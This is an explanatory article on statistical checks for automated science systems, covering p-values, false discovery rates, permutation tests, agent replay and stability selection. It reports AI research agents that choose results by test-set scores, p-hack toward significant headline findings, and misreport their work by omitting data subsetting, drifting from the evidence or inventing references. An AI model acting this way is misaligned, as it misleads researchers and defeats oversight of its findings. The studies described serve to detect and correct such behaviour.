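# Automated statistical validation of machine-discovered models

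## Why automated searches report findings that are not there

Automated statistical validation means building statistical tests into a research system so that the system withholds or labels its weak results. This matters because machines now make discoveries as well as calculations. In 2009 Adam, a laboratory robot for yeast genetics, became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of the field (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), recounts that Adam's makers logged hypotheses in machine-readable form, so outsiders could audit each claim. Adam's successors run on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text and code, and some carry a project from a question to a finished manuscript.

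Even without automation, anyone who tries enough models on one dataset will find some that fit by luck. An automated system can try more models, faster, and then write up the best-fitting one in confident prose.

### One turn of a discovery loop

A discovery loop is an automated cycle that proposes a model or hypothesis, tests it on data, and uses the result to choose the next one. In *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), for example, an LLM generates varied hypotheses, an algorithm picks the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and a fitting step refines them against the new data. A candidate is any model, equation, association or hypothesis that the loop has proposed but not yet accepted. A gate is a test with a pass mark that a candidate must meet before the system may report it as supported.

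*CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-imaging system that can test, for example, whether the hippocampus, a region important for memory, shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. An LLM first writes a plan to compare hippocampal volume between patients with dementia and healthy people in one collection of scans, adjusting for age, sex, head size, site and scanner, and then to repeat the comparison in a second collection. Ordinary code fits the model and stores the numbers, and the LLM drafts the finding. If the result fails, the LLM may propose a revised analysis, and the cycle starts again.

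Gates can check the work at several points along this path. Before the code reads any outcome data, a gate can stop a plan whose sample is too small for the effect it targets. After the analysis runs, other gates can check whether the result holds after correcting for everything the system tried, and under other reasonable analyses. The second collection of scans allows a test on new people. Just before publication, a gate can compare the draft with the stored record; CONFIRM discards any value that differs. The step from a failed result to the next proposal also needs a guard, because the system revises the analysis after seeing the data. CONFIRM counts the hypotheses tried and makes its test stricter as the count grows.

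The evidence suggests that LLMs are poor judges of such results. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked preprint authors to rate hypotheses that LLMs had generated from puzzles in the authors' own papers. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while LLM judges put nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35. The models also seldom proposed that an expected effect was absent, but human authors did so in only 0.8% of papers, so this matters less here than the difference in judgment. The study tested ideas rather than finished analyses, but Wei and colleagues found that LLM judges endorsed spurious imaging results even when shown the evidence against them.

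### The statistical terms

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the claimed effect is absent. *An AI Co-Data-Scientist for Prioritizing Candidate Biomarkers from Wearable Sensor Data* (Kim, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDaS, a system that searches smartwatch and phone data for signs of illness. One of its candidates links depression to night-to-night variation in sleep length. The null hypothesis here is that the two are unrelated.

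The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The sleep candidate had a correlation of 0.252 and a p-value below 0.001, so if there were no real relation, a correlation at least that strong would turn up in fewer than one dataset in a thousand. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the calculation also assumes everything else about the study went as described, including that nobody picked the result for presentation because its p-value was small. An automated search violates that last assumption unless its designers take steps to prevent it.

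A false positive is a result that passes the test although the null hypothesis is true. With the usual p-value cut-off of 0.05, this happens in one in twenty tests of a true null hypothesis. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, simulated 100,000 comparisons between two groups of 16 drawn from the same population. Five per cent of the comparisons were "significant", and the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

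A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size when that effect exists. When Colquhoun gave the two groups a true difference of one standard deviation, 78% of the simulated tests detected it, so the power was 0.78.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of reported findings that are false. People often take it to equal the cut-off, and it can be far higher. Suppose a loop runs 1,000 tests and 100 of the candidates are real. With power at 80% it finds 80 of them. The other 900 candidates yield 45 false positives, so 45 of the 125 positives, or 36%, are false. The answer moves a great deal with the inputs:

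| Share of candidates that are real | Power | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 400 | 25 | 6% |
| 10% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 10% | 30% | 30 | 45 | 60% |
| 1% | 80% | 8 | about 50 | 86% |

The 6% and 36% cases are Colquhoun's, and the low-power case comes from *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?*, which describes power of 30% as common in published neuroscience. Nobody knows in advance what share of a loop's candidates are real. But a loop that generates candidates cheaply has little reason to be choosy, and that pushes it toward the bottom of the table. (Colquhoun later regretted the label. In *Response to comment by Loiselle & Ramchandra (2015)* he noted that statisticians mostly use "false discovery rate" when correcting many tests at once, whereas he was interpreting a single one.)

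Held-out data are kept away from the search and used only to test its results. For example, a search might fit its equations to data from 800 patients and then score the chosen equation once on data from 200 others.

### Two hundred candidates fitted to noise

Suppose a loop tests 200 candidate predictors against an outcome, and all of them, including the outcome, are independent random numbers, so there are no real relationships to find. Each candidate still has a one-in-twenty chance of a p-value below 0.05, so the loop will produce 200 × 0.05 = 10 "significant" results on average. The chance of getting none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about one in 28,500.

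The best of the 200 will look more than just significant. In half of all such searches, the smallest p-value is below 0.0035. Even with a stricter cut-off of 0.001, which Colquhoun recommends for a single test, about 18% of these searches produce at least one p-value below it.

If the system reports only its best candidate, the reader sees one hypothesis, one test and, say, p = 0.003. The p-value is calculated correctly, but nobody can interpret it without knowing about the other 199 tests, because any method of correcting for multiple tests depends on how many there were. The reported effect size is misleading too. In Colquhoun's simulation of a real effect, the tests that reached significance overstated it by 14% on average, because samples that exaggerate an effect by chance are more likely to reach significance. The noise example contains no real effect, so the entire reported effect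 is due to chance.

Testing on held-out data would expose most of these false findings, because the winning candidate has only a one-in-twenty chance of passing on fresh data. This protection lasts only while the held-out data play no part in the search, and some systems break that condition. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that write machine-learning papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They took five completed experiments from a project, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the test scores while leaving the training and validation scores unchanged. They then had each system choose which experiment to report. Both systems favoured experiments with strong test scores even where the other scores were weak, which made the test set part of the search.

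Uncounted tests can also be spread across many separate papers. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) collected 341 papers that each tied one factor to one health condition using NHANES, a US national health survey. They found about four such papers a year up to 2021 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Twenty-eight of the papers reported a significant association with depression, and none corrected for the tests in the others. After correction for all 28 tests, only 13 associations remained significant. The other 15 could still be real. The true number of tests is also higher than 28, because a search of published papers misses the analyses that researchers ran and dropped.

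These false findings are hard to detect from the finished paper alone. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that readers cannot tell a result that came from tuning the analysis until it passed from a genuine discovery. Luo and colleagues had an LLM audit machine-written research for methodological flaws. Its verdicts were right 51% of the time when it had only the paper, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it had the system's logs and code.

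### Three kinds of error

A winning candidate from the noise example is a chance result. Statistical gates can control how often such results are accepted as findings if they use either an accurate count of the tests or data that the search never used.

Other false findings rest on a real pattern in the data. Suppose most of the dementia patients had their scans at one hospital and most of the healthy people at another, and the two scanners measure volume slightly differently. The measured volumes will then differ between the groups, and a larger sample from the same hospitals will show the same difference with a smaller p-value. The scanner is a confound, a variable linked to both the supposed cause and the outcome, which can create an apparent effect. A significance test cannot catch it because the difference is not due to chance in sampling. CONFIRM's gate fails a claim when a measured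 site or scanner variable differs between the groups and the analysis leaves it out, but it cannot catch a confound that nobody measured.

The remaining error arises in the writing, where a report may claim more than a sound analysis shows. In one trial, Luo and colleagues flipped 30% of the test labels, so accuracy above 70% was suspicious. Agent Laboratory reported 71%. Its code had used only part of the dataset, and its paper did not mention this. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "claim drift" for a mismatch between an accepted claim and its sources, code or experiments. Its audit found claim drift in 3.6% to 16.7% of claims from the team's own system, which was built to prevent it, and at higher rates in three other systems. *ScientistOne* (2026) audited 75 papers and found that no comparison system produced papers free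 of such failures, which included invented references and descriptions of methods that did not exist. Both audits come from teams with a competing system to promote, but their findings agree with those of Luo and colleagues, who had no system in the comparison.

The way to catch a misdescribed dataset is to check the text against the record of what ran, because p-values do not detect this error. Statistical gates help only indirectly, by adding a result to that record that the text must match.

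### Checks that current systems lack

Ding and colleagues screened 125 works and recorded what the makers of 24 runnable research systems, mostly in computing, disclose. The makers released code for 20 of the systems, but released the random seeds or execution traces that would let an outsider reproduce a run for only nine. For eight systems, they did not disclose how they selected the result they reported.

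The survey's claims about statistics are blunter than its other claims but less well supported. It names three checks that current systems most often omit: power analysis, registering the main comparison in advance, and disclosing every test attempted. It also reports that independent checks for confounds are almost absent. These claims are based on the authors' reading of the literature. They did not count, for example, how many of the 24 systems run a power analysis.

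The survey's percentages also have limits. Only one coder read the full papers. A second coder, who read only the abstracts, agreed with the first 90% of the time on whether materials were released, but only 60% of the time on whether result selection was disclosed. A system that openly reports the best of 200 runs also meets the survey's standard for disclosure, but readers still need to know what happened in the other 199 runs.

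The survey also found that nine of the systems use their results to choose the next step. It found only one, a materials-science platform older than LLM agents, in which an outside check, a physical measurement, determines that step. Seven follow an internal score, and the released material for the last does not show how the feedback works. A system that follows its own score has no independent way to detect when that score no longer reflects the truth.

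### What it means to flag a result

When a candidate fails a gate, the system can withhold the claim. CONFIRM does this and attaches a diagnosis, such as "fragile" or "under-powered". The system can also downgrade the claim to a weaker category. CoDaS sorts its candidates under labels that include "conditional", "exploratory" and "unstable", and presents even the best ones as hypotheses for later study. Or the system can report the result together with the test it failed. For the noise example, the report would read: "This predictor had the smallest p-value of 200 tested (p = 0.003) and did not pass correction for 200 tests."

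Withholding a claim that fails a test protects a hurried reader, but if the system also deletes the record, it hides failed tests just as selective reporting does. Downgrading the claim keeps it visible, but relies on readers heeding the label. Naming the failed test gives the most information, but requires the most from the reader.

A flag also does not show that the effect is absent. Greenland and colleagues list that inference as a common misreading of a large p-value, which may mean only that the data cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. If the hippocampus study fails for lack of power, the sample was too small to settle the question. A loop that records this failure as "no effect" and drops the hypothesis makes a new mistake that a gate against false positives will not catch.

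## Permutation tests against shuffled data

A permutation test compares a result with those obtained after shuffling the data to destroy the claimed relation. Suppose an automated system reports that night-to-night variation in sleep predicts depression. The test randomly reassigns the depression scores among the participants, repeats the analysis, and records how strong a relation it finds. Doing this many times shows what chance alone can produce with this dataset and analysis. The method suits automated systems because it needs only a score for the result and code that can be rerun. Nobody has to work out in theory how that score varies by chance, which helps when a machine has only just built the model.

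### The procedure

1. Choose a score for which larger means stronger evidence, such as a correlation, a difference between two group means, or a model's accuracy on data left out of the fit.
2. Compute the score on the real data.
3. Shuffle the data in a way that breaks the claimed relation and leaves everything else as it was.
4. Compute the score on the shuffled data with the same code.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are B shuffled scores, and count those at least as good as the real one.
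6. Compute p = (1 + count) / (B + 1) and compare it with the pass mark.

A permutation test on a very small dataset can be done by hand. Suppose the hippocampus measures 2.9, 3.0 and 3.2 cubic centimetres in three patients with dementia, and 3.1, 3.5 and 3.6 in three healthy people. The score is the healthy mean minus the patient mean, about 0.37. There are 20 ways to assign three "healthy" labels to six people, including the real one. Of the other 19, only labelling 3.2, 3.5 and 3.6 as healthy gives a difference at least as large. Counting the real labelling too, p = (1 + 1) / (19 + 1) = 0.10.

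Even a perfect separation of the groups would have given p = 1/20 = 0.05. With six people, no result can pass a threshold of 0.01, and a loop can calculate this before it runs the study.

With 20 patients and 20 healthy people, there are about 138 billion ways to assign the labels, so software draws a random sample of them. If 11 of 999 random shuffles match or beat the real score, p = (11 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.012.

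### Why p can never be zero

The added 1 in the formula counts the real data as one of the possible arrangements. Without it, p would be 0/999 = 0 when none of 999 shuffles reaches the real score.

If the null hypothesis is true, the real labelling is one more random labelling, so its score is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all B + 1 scores (ignoring ties). The chance that it comes first is 1/(B + 1). The chance that at most b shuffled scores match or beat it is (b + 1)/(B + 1), which is the formula above. The result is therefore an exact probability, even when B is small.

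Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out what happens when software leaves out the 1. With 20 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, the true false-positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, so the mistake hardly matters for a single test, but it matters a great deal across thousands of tests. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene differs between the groups. Corrections for multiple testing cannot remove these, because they multiply the p-values or lower the threshold, and a p-value of zero stays below the threshold either way. A loop that sorts its candidates by p-value would put those 30 at the top of the list.

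Random shuffles can repeat an arrangement or reproduce the original one. This makes the formula slightly too cautious, which is the safe direction.

More shuffles usually help, but *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) shows that adding a few can make a test less likely to detect a real effect. For example, at a cut-off of 0.05 with 19 shuffles, a candidate passes if it beats all 19. With 20 shuffles it must beat all 20, because one miss gives a p-value of 2/21, which is above 0.05. A candidate needs at least 39 shuffles to pass with one miss. Round choices such as 99 or 999 avoid this loss of power, although the strict thresholds used for hundreds of tests require many more shuffles.

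### What may be shuffled

A permutation test requires the observations to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that every reordering of them is equally probable. An analyst can check a proposed shuffle by asking whether the shuffled dataset would be as likely as the real one if the effect were absent.

If the people in a study are independent of one another and diagnosis makes no difference to the measurement, anyone's diagnosis label could have gone with anyone's measurement, so the test can shuffle the labels freely. The null hypothesis is that the two groups have the same distribution, not just the same mean, so a small p-value can come from a difference in spread. Shuffling the diagnosis labels also breaks their link with the scanner used, so a difference caused by the scanner can produce a small p-value too. In a randomised experiment, the shuffle should copy the randomisation.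 If a trial assigned half of the participants at each of four sites to treatment, the test should shuffle treatment labels only within each site.

Automated discovery loops often compare a new model with an old one on the same held-out cases. A sign-flip test subtracts the old model's error from the new model's on each case. If neither model is better, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test flips the signs at random many times and recomputes the average difference each time. Pooling all the errors and shuffling them would discard the pairing, and the variation between easy and hard cases would then hide a modest improvement. The number of cases on which the models differ limits how small the p-value can be. With only four such cases, there are 16 possible sign patterns, so a two-sided test cannot give a p-value below 2/16, or 0.125.

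When a label applies to a whole person or cluster, a permutation test must shuffle it between people or clusters. Suppose a smartwatch study follows ten people for 100 nights each, and five of them have depression. All 100 of a person's nights must keep the same label, which leaves 252 ways to assign the labels. Shuffling the 1,000 nights separately treats each night as independent evidence. If stable differences between people account for half of the variation in sleep, the test will then produce a "significant" difference in nearly four out of five studies in which depression has no effect.

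**Blocks and shifts of time series.** In a time series, each day's value usually resembles the previous day's, and shuffling the days destroys that resemblance along with the relation under test. Suppose that in each of two unrelated series, every value is 0.9 times the previous day's plus fresh noise. Both series drift slowly, so they often move together or apart by chance, and their correlation varies about three times as widely as it would if the days were independent. Shuffling removes this drift, so the shuffled correlations cluster too tightly around zero. At a cut-off of 0.05, a test that shuffles days will give a false positive for about half of such pairs.

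One remedy is to shift one series relative to the other by a random number of days and wrap the end round to the beginning. This preserves the day-to-day correlation within each series and changes only their alignment. Another is to cut one series into blocks longer than the time over which its values stay correlated, then shuffle the blocks. Both remedies are approximate because they create artificial joins. They also leave few distinct arrangements. A record of 200 days has only 199 possible shifts, and neighbouring shifts give nearly the same score. Both remedies also assume that the series behaves the same way throughout. If two series both rise over the year, the true alignment will score better than most of the shifted ones even if the series are unrelated.

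### Testing the test

The designers of a discovery loop can check its statistical gate by running it on cases where they know the null hypothesis is true. Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, did this for a system in which an LLM proposes changes to a classifier. A fixed program, which the LLM does not write, judges whether each change helps.

The original validation method was a t-test on cross-validation scores. Cross-validation splits the data into parts called folds, fits the model on all but one, scores it on the remaining one, and repeats until every fold has been used for scoring. A t-test checks whether the average improvement is large compared with its scatter, and it assumes that the scores are independent. Fold scores are not independent, because the models were trained on largely the same data.

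Sargsyan ran both tests over 4,000 trials in which the two models were equally good, with a nominal cut-off of 0.05. A paired sign-flip permutation test on held-out cases rejected the null hypothesis at a rate of 0.049, which is within sampling error of 0.05. The cross-validated t-test rejected it at a rate of 0.37. A gate based on the t-test would accept more than a third of worthless improvements, not the nominal one in twenty. Running the test outside the LLM's control would not have helped, because the fault was in the test itself.

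The same two tests then judged five proposals on a standard dataset of chemical measurements of wines:

| Proposed change | p, cross-validated t-test | p, permutation test |
|---|---|---|
| Different kernel (radial basis function) | 1.000 | 0.856 |
| Rescaling the features | 0.00004 | 0.250 |
| Tuning the regularisation | 0.00006 | 1.000 |
| Polynomial kernel | 0.016 | 0.773 |
| Selecting a subset of features | 0.00009 | 0.125 |

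Under the t-test, rescaling, regularisation and feature selection count as discoveries, even against thresholds far stricter than 0.05. Under the permutation test nothing does.

The three changes may still be useful. Sargsyan notes that rescaling does help on these data. The comparison also changed the held-out data as well as the test, because the permutation test used a separate small set of held-out wines for each proposal and so had little power. But the tiny p-values overstated the evidence, because they came from counting thirty overlapping folds as thirty independent observations. On a larger artificial dataset, with about 720 held-out points per proposal, the permutation test detected all three real improvements that Sargsyan had included, with p-values of 0.0008 or less, and gave p = 1.0 for both changes that made no difference.

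### Shuffling the whole search

The loop described so far tests a single candidate model. Usually the model being tested was chosen from many because it scored well, and then the test's result depends heavily on which step the code repeats on each shuffled dataset.

The earlier loop fitted 200 random predictors to a random outcome and reported the best, with p = 0.003. Suppose it now runs a permutation test on that predictor alone. It shuffles the outcome 999 times, recomputes the correlation each time, and again gets a p-value of about 0.003. This result means that a predictor picked in advance would rarely do so well by chance, but the loop picked this one after comparing all 200.

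Suppose instead that the loop repeats the entire search on every shuffled dataset, trying all 200 predictors and keeping the best score. The best score from the real data is now compared with the best scores from the shuffled data. The chance that the best of 200 independent noise predictors reaches p = 0.003 or lower is 1 − 0.997²⁰⁰, or about 0.45. So roughly 450 of the 999 shuffled searches will do at least as well as the real one, and the p-value rises to about 0.45, so the finding is correctly judged not significant.

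*Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) measured the difference for machine-learning pipelines on data with no real effect, at a cut-off of 0.05:

| Candidate pipelines | Shuffling for the winner only | Rerunning the search on each shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0% false positives | 3.3% |
| 8 | 24.0% | 4.0% |

The two methods gave identical results with a single candidate, since there was nothing to select. The inflated rates are lower than the 19% and 34% that four and eight independent tests would produce, presumably because pipelines that learn from the same data tend to succeed and fail together. Rerunning the search accounts for this without anyone having to count the tests or estimate how much they overlap. Shuffling the outcome leaves the relations among the candidates intact, so 200 near-copies of one predictor receive a much smaller penalty than 200 unrelated ones.

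For each shuffle, a permutation test has to repeat every step that uses the outcome. If a loop picks the ten predictors that correlate best with the outcome before it starts shuffling, the test doesn't account for most of the selection. *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity using motion-corrected QSM MRI* (2026) shuffled the severity scores across patients and repeated all the tuning, fitting and held-out scoring for each of 200 shuffles. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 1/201, or about 0.005.

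The null hypothesis of a permutation test against shuffled data is that none of the variables searched is related to the outcome. A small p-value is evidence that the winning model has found a real relationship, but in a model with ten variables, perhaps only one is related to the outcome.

The obvious drawback is computing time. A search that takes an hour needs about 42 days of computing for 999 shuffles, though they can run in parallel. It can also be unclear what to shuffle when the searcher is an LLM that may choose its own outcome, population and method. In a randomised trial, one can shuffle the treatment and run the LLM on the result, but a collection of survey data from 46 countries has no clear equivalent. The LLM's chosen analysis has a null hypothesis about one relation, which does not specify how the other columns should look, even though any of them might have influenced the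 choice.

### Replaying a coding agent

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) offer a way around this problem in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They asked four coding agents, which are LLMs that can read files and write and run programs, for "one compelling, defensible finding" from simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. The agents presented a significant result as their main finding between 54% and 98% of the time.

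An operator can reset an agent, give it slightly different data, and see whether it makes the same choice, whereas a human analyst who has seen the data cannot start afresh. Suppose the probability that an agent reports a particular analysis falls linearly from about 1 when the p-value is near 0 to about 0 when it is near 1. Gunsilius and colleagues show that, when there is no effect, 9.75% of the reported p-values will then fall below 0.05, rather than 5%. If the agent's preference for low p-values were known, one could correct this distortion exactly. Their method estimates that preference by replaying the agent.

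The agent first analyses the full dataset and hands over a p-value together with the program that computed it. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data and runs that program on each, which is cheap. The subsamples fall into two groups: those where the analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally, and the rest. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt, then analyses each subsample from scratch, and the researcher records whether it settles on the same model and null hypothesis. If it does so equally often in both groups, the result did not influence the choice and the p-value stands. Otherwise, with u for the original p-value, a₁ for the share of favourable subsamples on which the agent repeats its choice, and a₀ for the share of the others,

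corrected p = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀).

The method uses subsamples rather than shuffled data because the datasets must resemble fresh draws from the same source. Sampling with replacement would produce duplicate rows, which an agent can detect and respond to. In early trials, agents spent time trying to explain sample sizes that did not match the data description, so the researchers began updating the description to match.

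One of their applications uses data from an economics paper in which David Card and Alan Krueger compared 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Asked for the most statistically compelling finding it could justify, OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported that the rise had added about three employees per restaurant (p = 0.0252). In the replays, it chose the same analysis on 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6%) and on 133 of 1,850 others (7.2%). The corrected p-value is 0.0433, which is below 0.05, but its upper bound is 0.052 after allowing for the uncertainty from the finite number of replays, so the result no longer passes.

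The main results come from datasets on which the researchers knew the truth. For two of three published studies they shuffled the treatment labels, and for the third they added a made-up treatment, so that no effect could exist:

| Data | Datasets | Agent's own p below 0.05 | Passes after replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 99 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Real studies, shuffled or made-up treatment | 102 | 97.1% | 5.9% |
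| Simulated trial, employment up 6.2 points | 99 | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial, employment up 9.6 points | 99 | 100% | 87.9% |

In the first two rows every pass is a false positive, and the correction lowers the false positive rate from nearly 100% to about 5%. The corrected rates rest on five and six datasets respectively, so the true rates could plausibly range from 2% to 12%. The last two rows show the loss of power. A test of employment chosen in advance would have detected the smaller effect 79% of the time, compared with 49.5% for the replay test. Part of that gap arises because the agent sometimes chose an outcome that the programme did not affect.

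The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- **Independent units.** The people, or other units, must be independent of one another. Clusters can be kept whole, as when the researchers drew 16 of 46 countries with all their respondents, but time series are outside the method's scope.
- **Stable choices.** The results must sway the agent on a subsample as much as they do on the full data. A pattern that catches its attention among 2,000 people may be invisible among 200, and more replays cannot repair that.
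- **Repeated choices.** The agent has to choose the same analysis reasonably often. On 19 of the 99 simulated datasets without an effect, no replay did so, and the method then does not let the finding pass. Vague prompts make this more likely.
- **A valid test to start with.** The p-value must be one that would have been correct if somebody had fixed the analysis in advance. Replaying an agent that used the cross-validated t-test would not save it.
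- **Accurate reporting.** The agent must describe correctly what it did and recognise when two analyses are the same. For the restaurant data, the researchers had a stronger model check the matches.
- **An independent prompt.** If a person looks at the results and rewrites the prompt, that choice is part of the selection too, and nobody can replay it.

Replays take a lot of computing time. An agent sometimes took 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as its program took to run. The restaurant study used 3,000 replays for a single p-value, and the 102 datasets from real studies needed more than 24,000 in total. That much computing is justified for an important finding, but hardly for every candidate a loop produces.

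Agents often try to correct their own p-values, which takes less computation than the replay method. On the restaurant data, GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger model, counted the 26 analyses it had run and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, whereas the replay method gave 0.053. The agent's correction is flawed because its count depends on the data. In 200 further runs with the state labels shuffled, the count ranged from 12 to 1,252. The count also leaves out the analyses that the agent would have run if the data had looked different. In the simulated trials, no agent gave the corrected figure as the p-value of its headline finding.

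A researcher also cannot trust an agent after testing it only once. On the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeated its choice on 90% of the subsamples in both groups, so its p-value needed no correction. It wrote that it had chosen not to lead with the smallest of about 30 p-values. But on the simulated trials with no effect, it led with a significant finding 74% of the time.

### Simulating data from a fitted model

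Sometimes shuffling the data doesn't make sense, such as when a loop proposes a complete model of how the data arise and we want to know whether it fits. If the model can generate data, a test can build a null distribution by simulating many datasets from the fitted model and computing some feature of each, then check whether the real data's value is unusual in that distribution.

For example, suppose a loop proposes that daily hospital admissions follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The ratio of variance to mean will stay close to 1 in the simulated datasets. If the ratio in the real data is 2.5 and no simulation comes near it, the model does not account for the variation in the data. A small p-value here is evidence against the proposed model, whereas in the shuffling tests it is evidence for the proposed relation. A large p-value means only that this feature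 did not reveal a fault.

The hard part is deciding which features to compare. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) used an LLM for this, the now dated GPT-4 Turbo. Given a description of the dataset and the model's code, the LLM wrote small Python functions that each computed one feature. Ordinary code then ran the functions on the real and simulated data and corrected the p-values for the number of functions, typically 24. Because the LLM was not given the data, its suggestions were sometimes less useful, but the list of tests could not depend on the results. The correction therefore avoided the problem that undermines the coding agents' own counts.

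Li and colleagues tested the system on artificial measurements of radon in houses, which depended on the floor of the house and the uranium in the ground. The model under review left out the floor. Five of the LLM's 20 criticisms passed the significance test, and four of those correctly identified the floor as missing. Without the test, an LLM tended to recommend adding every available variable, including two that the researchers had planted as distractions. In a larger experiment, they gave the system datasets generated by the model under review, so any criticism was a false alarm. The rate of false alarms stayed close to the chosen cut-off. When another LLM used the significant criticisms to revise models written by human experts, the revised model predicted clearly better on 82% of the datasets.

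Simulation requires more trust than shuffling because its null distribution comes from a model someone wrote rather than from the data. If a loop compares two real series with simulated ones that contain no effect to judge whether the real ones are related, false positives will return when the simulation understates how slowly the real series vary.

*CriticAL* also repeats the error that Phipson and Smyth described 14 years earlier. Its formula divides the count by the number of simulations without adding 1 to each, and some of its sample criticisms report a p-value of 0.0, which remains zero after the correction for 24 tests. With 1,000 simulations, the correct value would be 1/1,001, or about 0.024 after the correction, and the criticism would fail a gate set at 0.01.

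## Stability checks on subsamples and alternative analyses

A stability check tests whether a finding reappears in part of the data or under another reasonable analysis. A result that depends on a few unusual patients, or on one way of measuring brain volume, will often disappear. Rerunning an analysis on resampled data is easy, and CoDaS does a version of it. Estimating how many false findings would still reappear is harder, but stability selection, a widely used method, puts an upper limit on the number.

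### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, start from any existing method that picks relevant variables out of a long list. A common choice is the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients so that many of them shrink to exactly zero. The variables left with non-zero coefficients count as selected. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Draw half of the observations at random, without replacement.
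2. Run the selection method on that half and note which variables it picks.
3. Repeat about 100 times, and work out the share of runs in which each variable appeared.
4. Keep every variable whose share is at least π, a threshold usually set between 0.6 and 0.9.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tried this on data linking the activity of 4,088 bacterial genes to vitamin production in 115 samples. They shuffled all but six of the genes across the samples, so any shuffled gene that the method picked was a false selection. An ordinary lasso, tuned by cross-validation, picked 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked the genes by how often the lasso selected them across half-samples, the top four were all unshuffled. When they also varied the lasso's penalty at random, all six unshuffled genes ranked above every shuffled one.

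### The limit on false selections

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that, under certain assumptions,

E[V] ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p).

Here V is the number of irrelevant variables that the procedure keeps, and E[V] is its average over many datasets of the same kind. There are p candidate variables, and the method selects an average of q of them on one half-sample. If the method runs with several penalty settings, q includes every variable selected under any of them. The threshold π must be above one half.

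In the loop that searched 200 random predictors, about ten are significant at the 0.05 level on any half-sample, so p = 200 and q = 10. With π = 0.9, the expected number of false selections is at most 100 / (0.8 × 200) = 0.625. With π = 0.6, the limit is 100 / (0.2 × 200) = 2.5. A single run on the full data would give about ten false selections.

The limit comes from splitting the data into two halves that share no observations. A noise predictor has a 10/200 = 0.05 chance of selection on each half, so the chance that both halves select it is 0.05² = 0.0025. If the data are split many times and a predictor is selected in 90% of all the halves, both halves must select it in at least 80% of the splits, because the 10% of halves that miss it can affect at most 20% of the splits. For a noise predictor, the share of splits in which both halves select it averages 0.0025, so the probability that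 this share reaches 0.8 is at most 0.0025/0.8, or about 0.003. Multiplying this bound by the 200 predictors gives the limit of 0.625.

The proof requires independent observations, a selection method that does no worse than random guessing, and irrelevant variables that are exchangeable, meaning that the method treats them all alike. Real data often violate this last assumption. For example, if body weight affects an outcome and waist size has no effect of its own, waist size will still appear in more half-samples than pure noise would, because it is correlated with weight. *2D Stability Selection* (2026) addresses such variables by adding random noise to the predictors as well as halving the data.

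Half-samples also provide no new data. Two random halves of a dataset share half of their members on average, so a chance pattern in the whole dataset shows up in many of them. The best noise predictor, with p = 0.003 on the full data, would reach p < 0.05 in about 58% of large half-samples, just below the threshold of π = 0.6. To reach p < 0.05 in 90% of them, a predictor needs a p-value of about 0.00005 on the full data. So for predictors tested one at a time, stability selection works much like a stricter p-value threshold.

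That strictness reduces power. A real effect that an ordinary test at 0.05 would detect 80% of the time passes about 41% of the time at π = 0.6 and 11% at π = 0.9. Correlated predictors can reduce power further. If two sensors record nearly the same sleep signal, the lasso may select one of them in half the runs and the other in the rest, so both fail even though the signal is real. Meinshausen and Bühlmann suggest also counting how often a run selects at least one member of such a group.

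### Tighter limits

Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, draw the half-samples in complementary pairs, so that each pair splits the data in two. The original limit then holds for any number of pairs and without the exchangeability assumption. However, it now applies to variables that the base method selects less often than average, rather than to those that are truly irrelevant. It therefore does not cover an irrelevant variable that the method selects often, like waist size above.

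They also tightened the limit by assuming that, for each of these rarely selected variables, the share of pairs in which both halves agree on selecting it has a distribution with a single peak. With the 50 pairs they recommend, the noise example gives:

| Threshold π | Original limit | Single-peak limit | Calculated number of false selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.3 | about 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.625 | 0.22 | about 0.01 |

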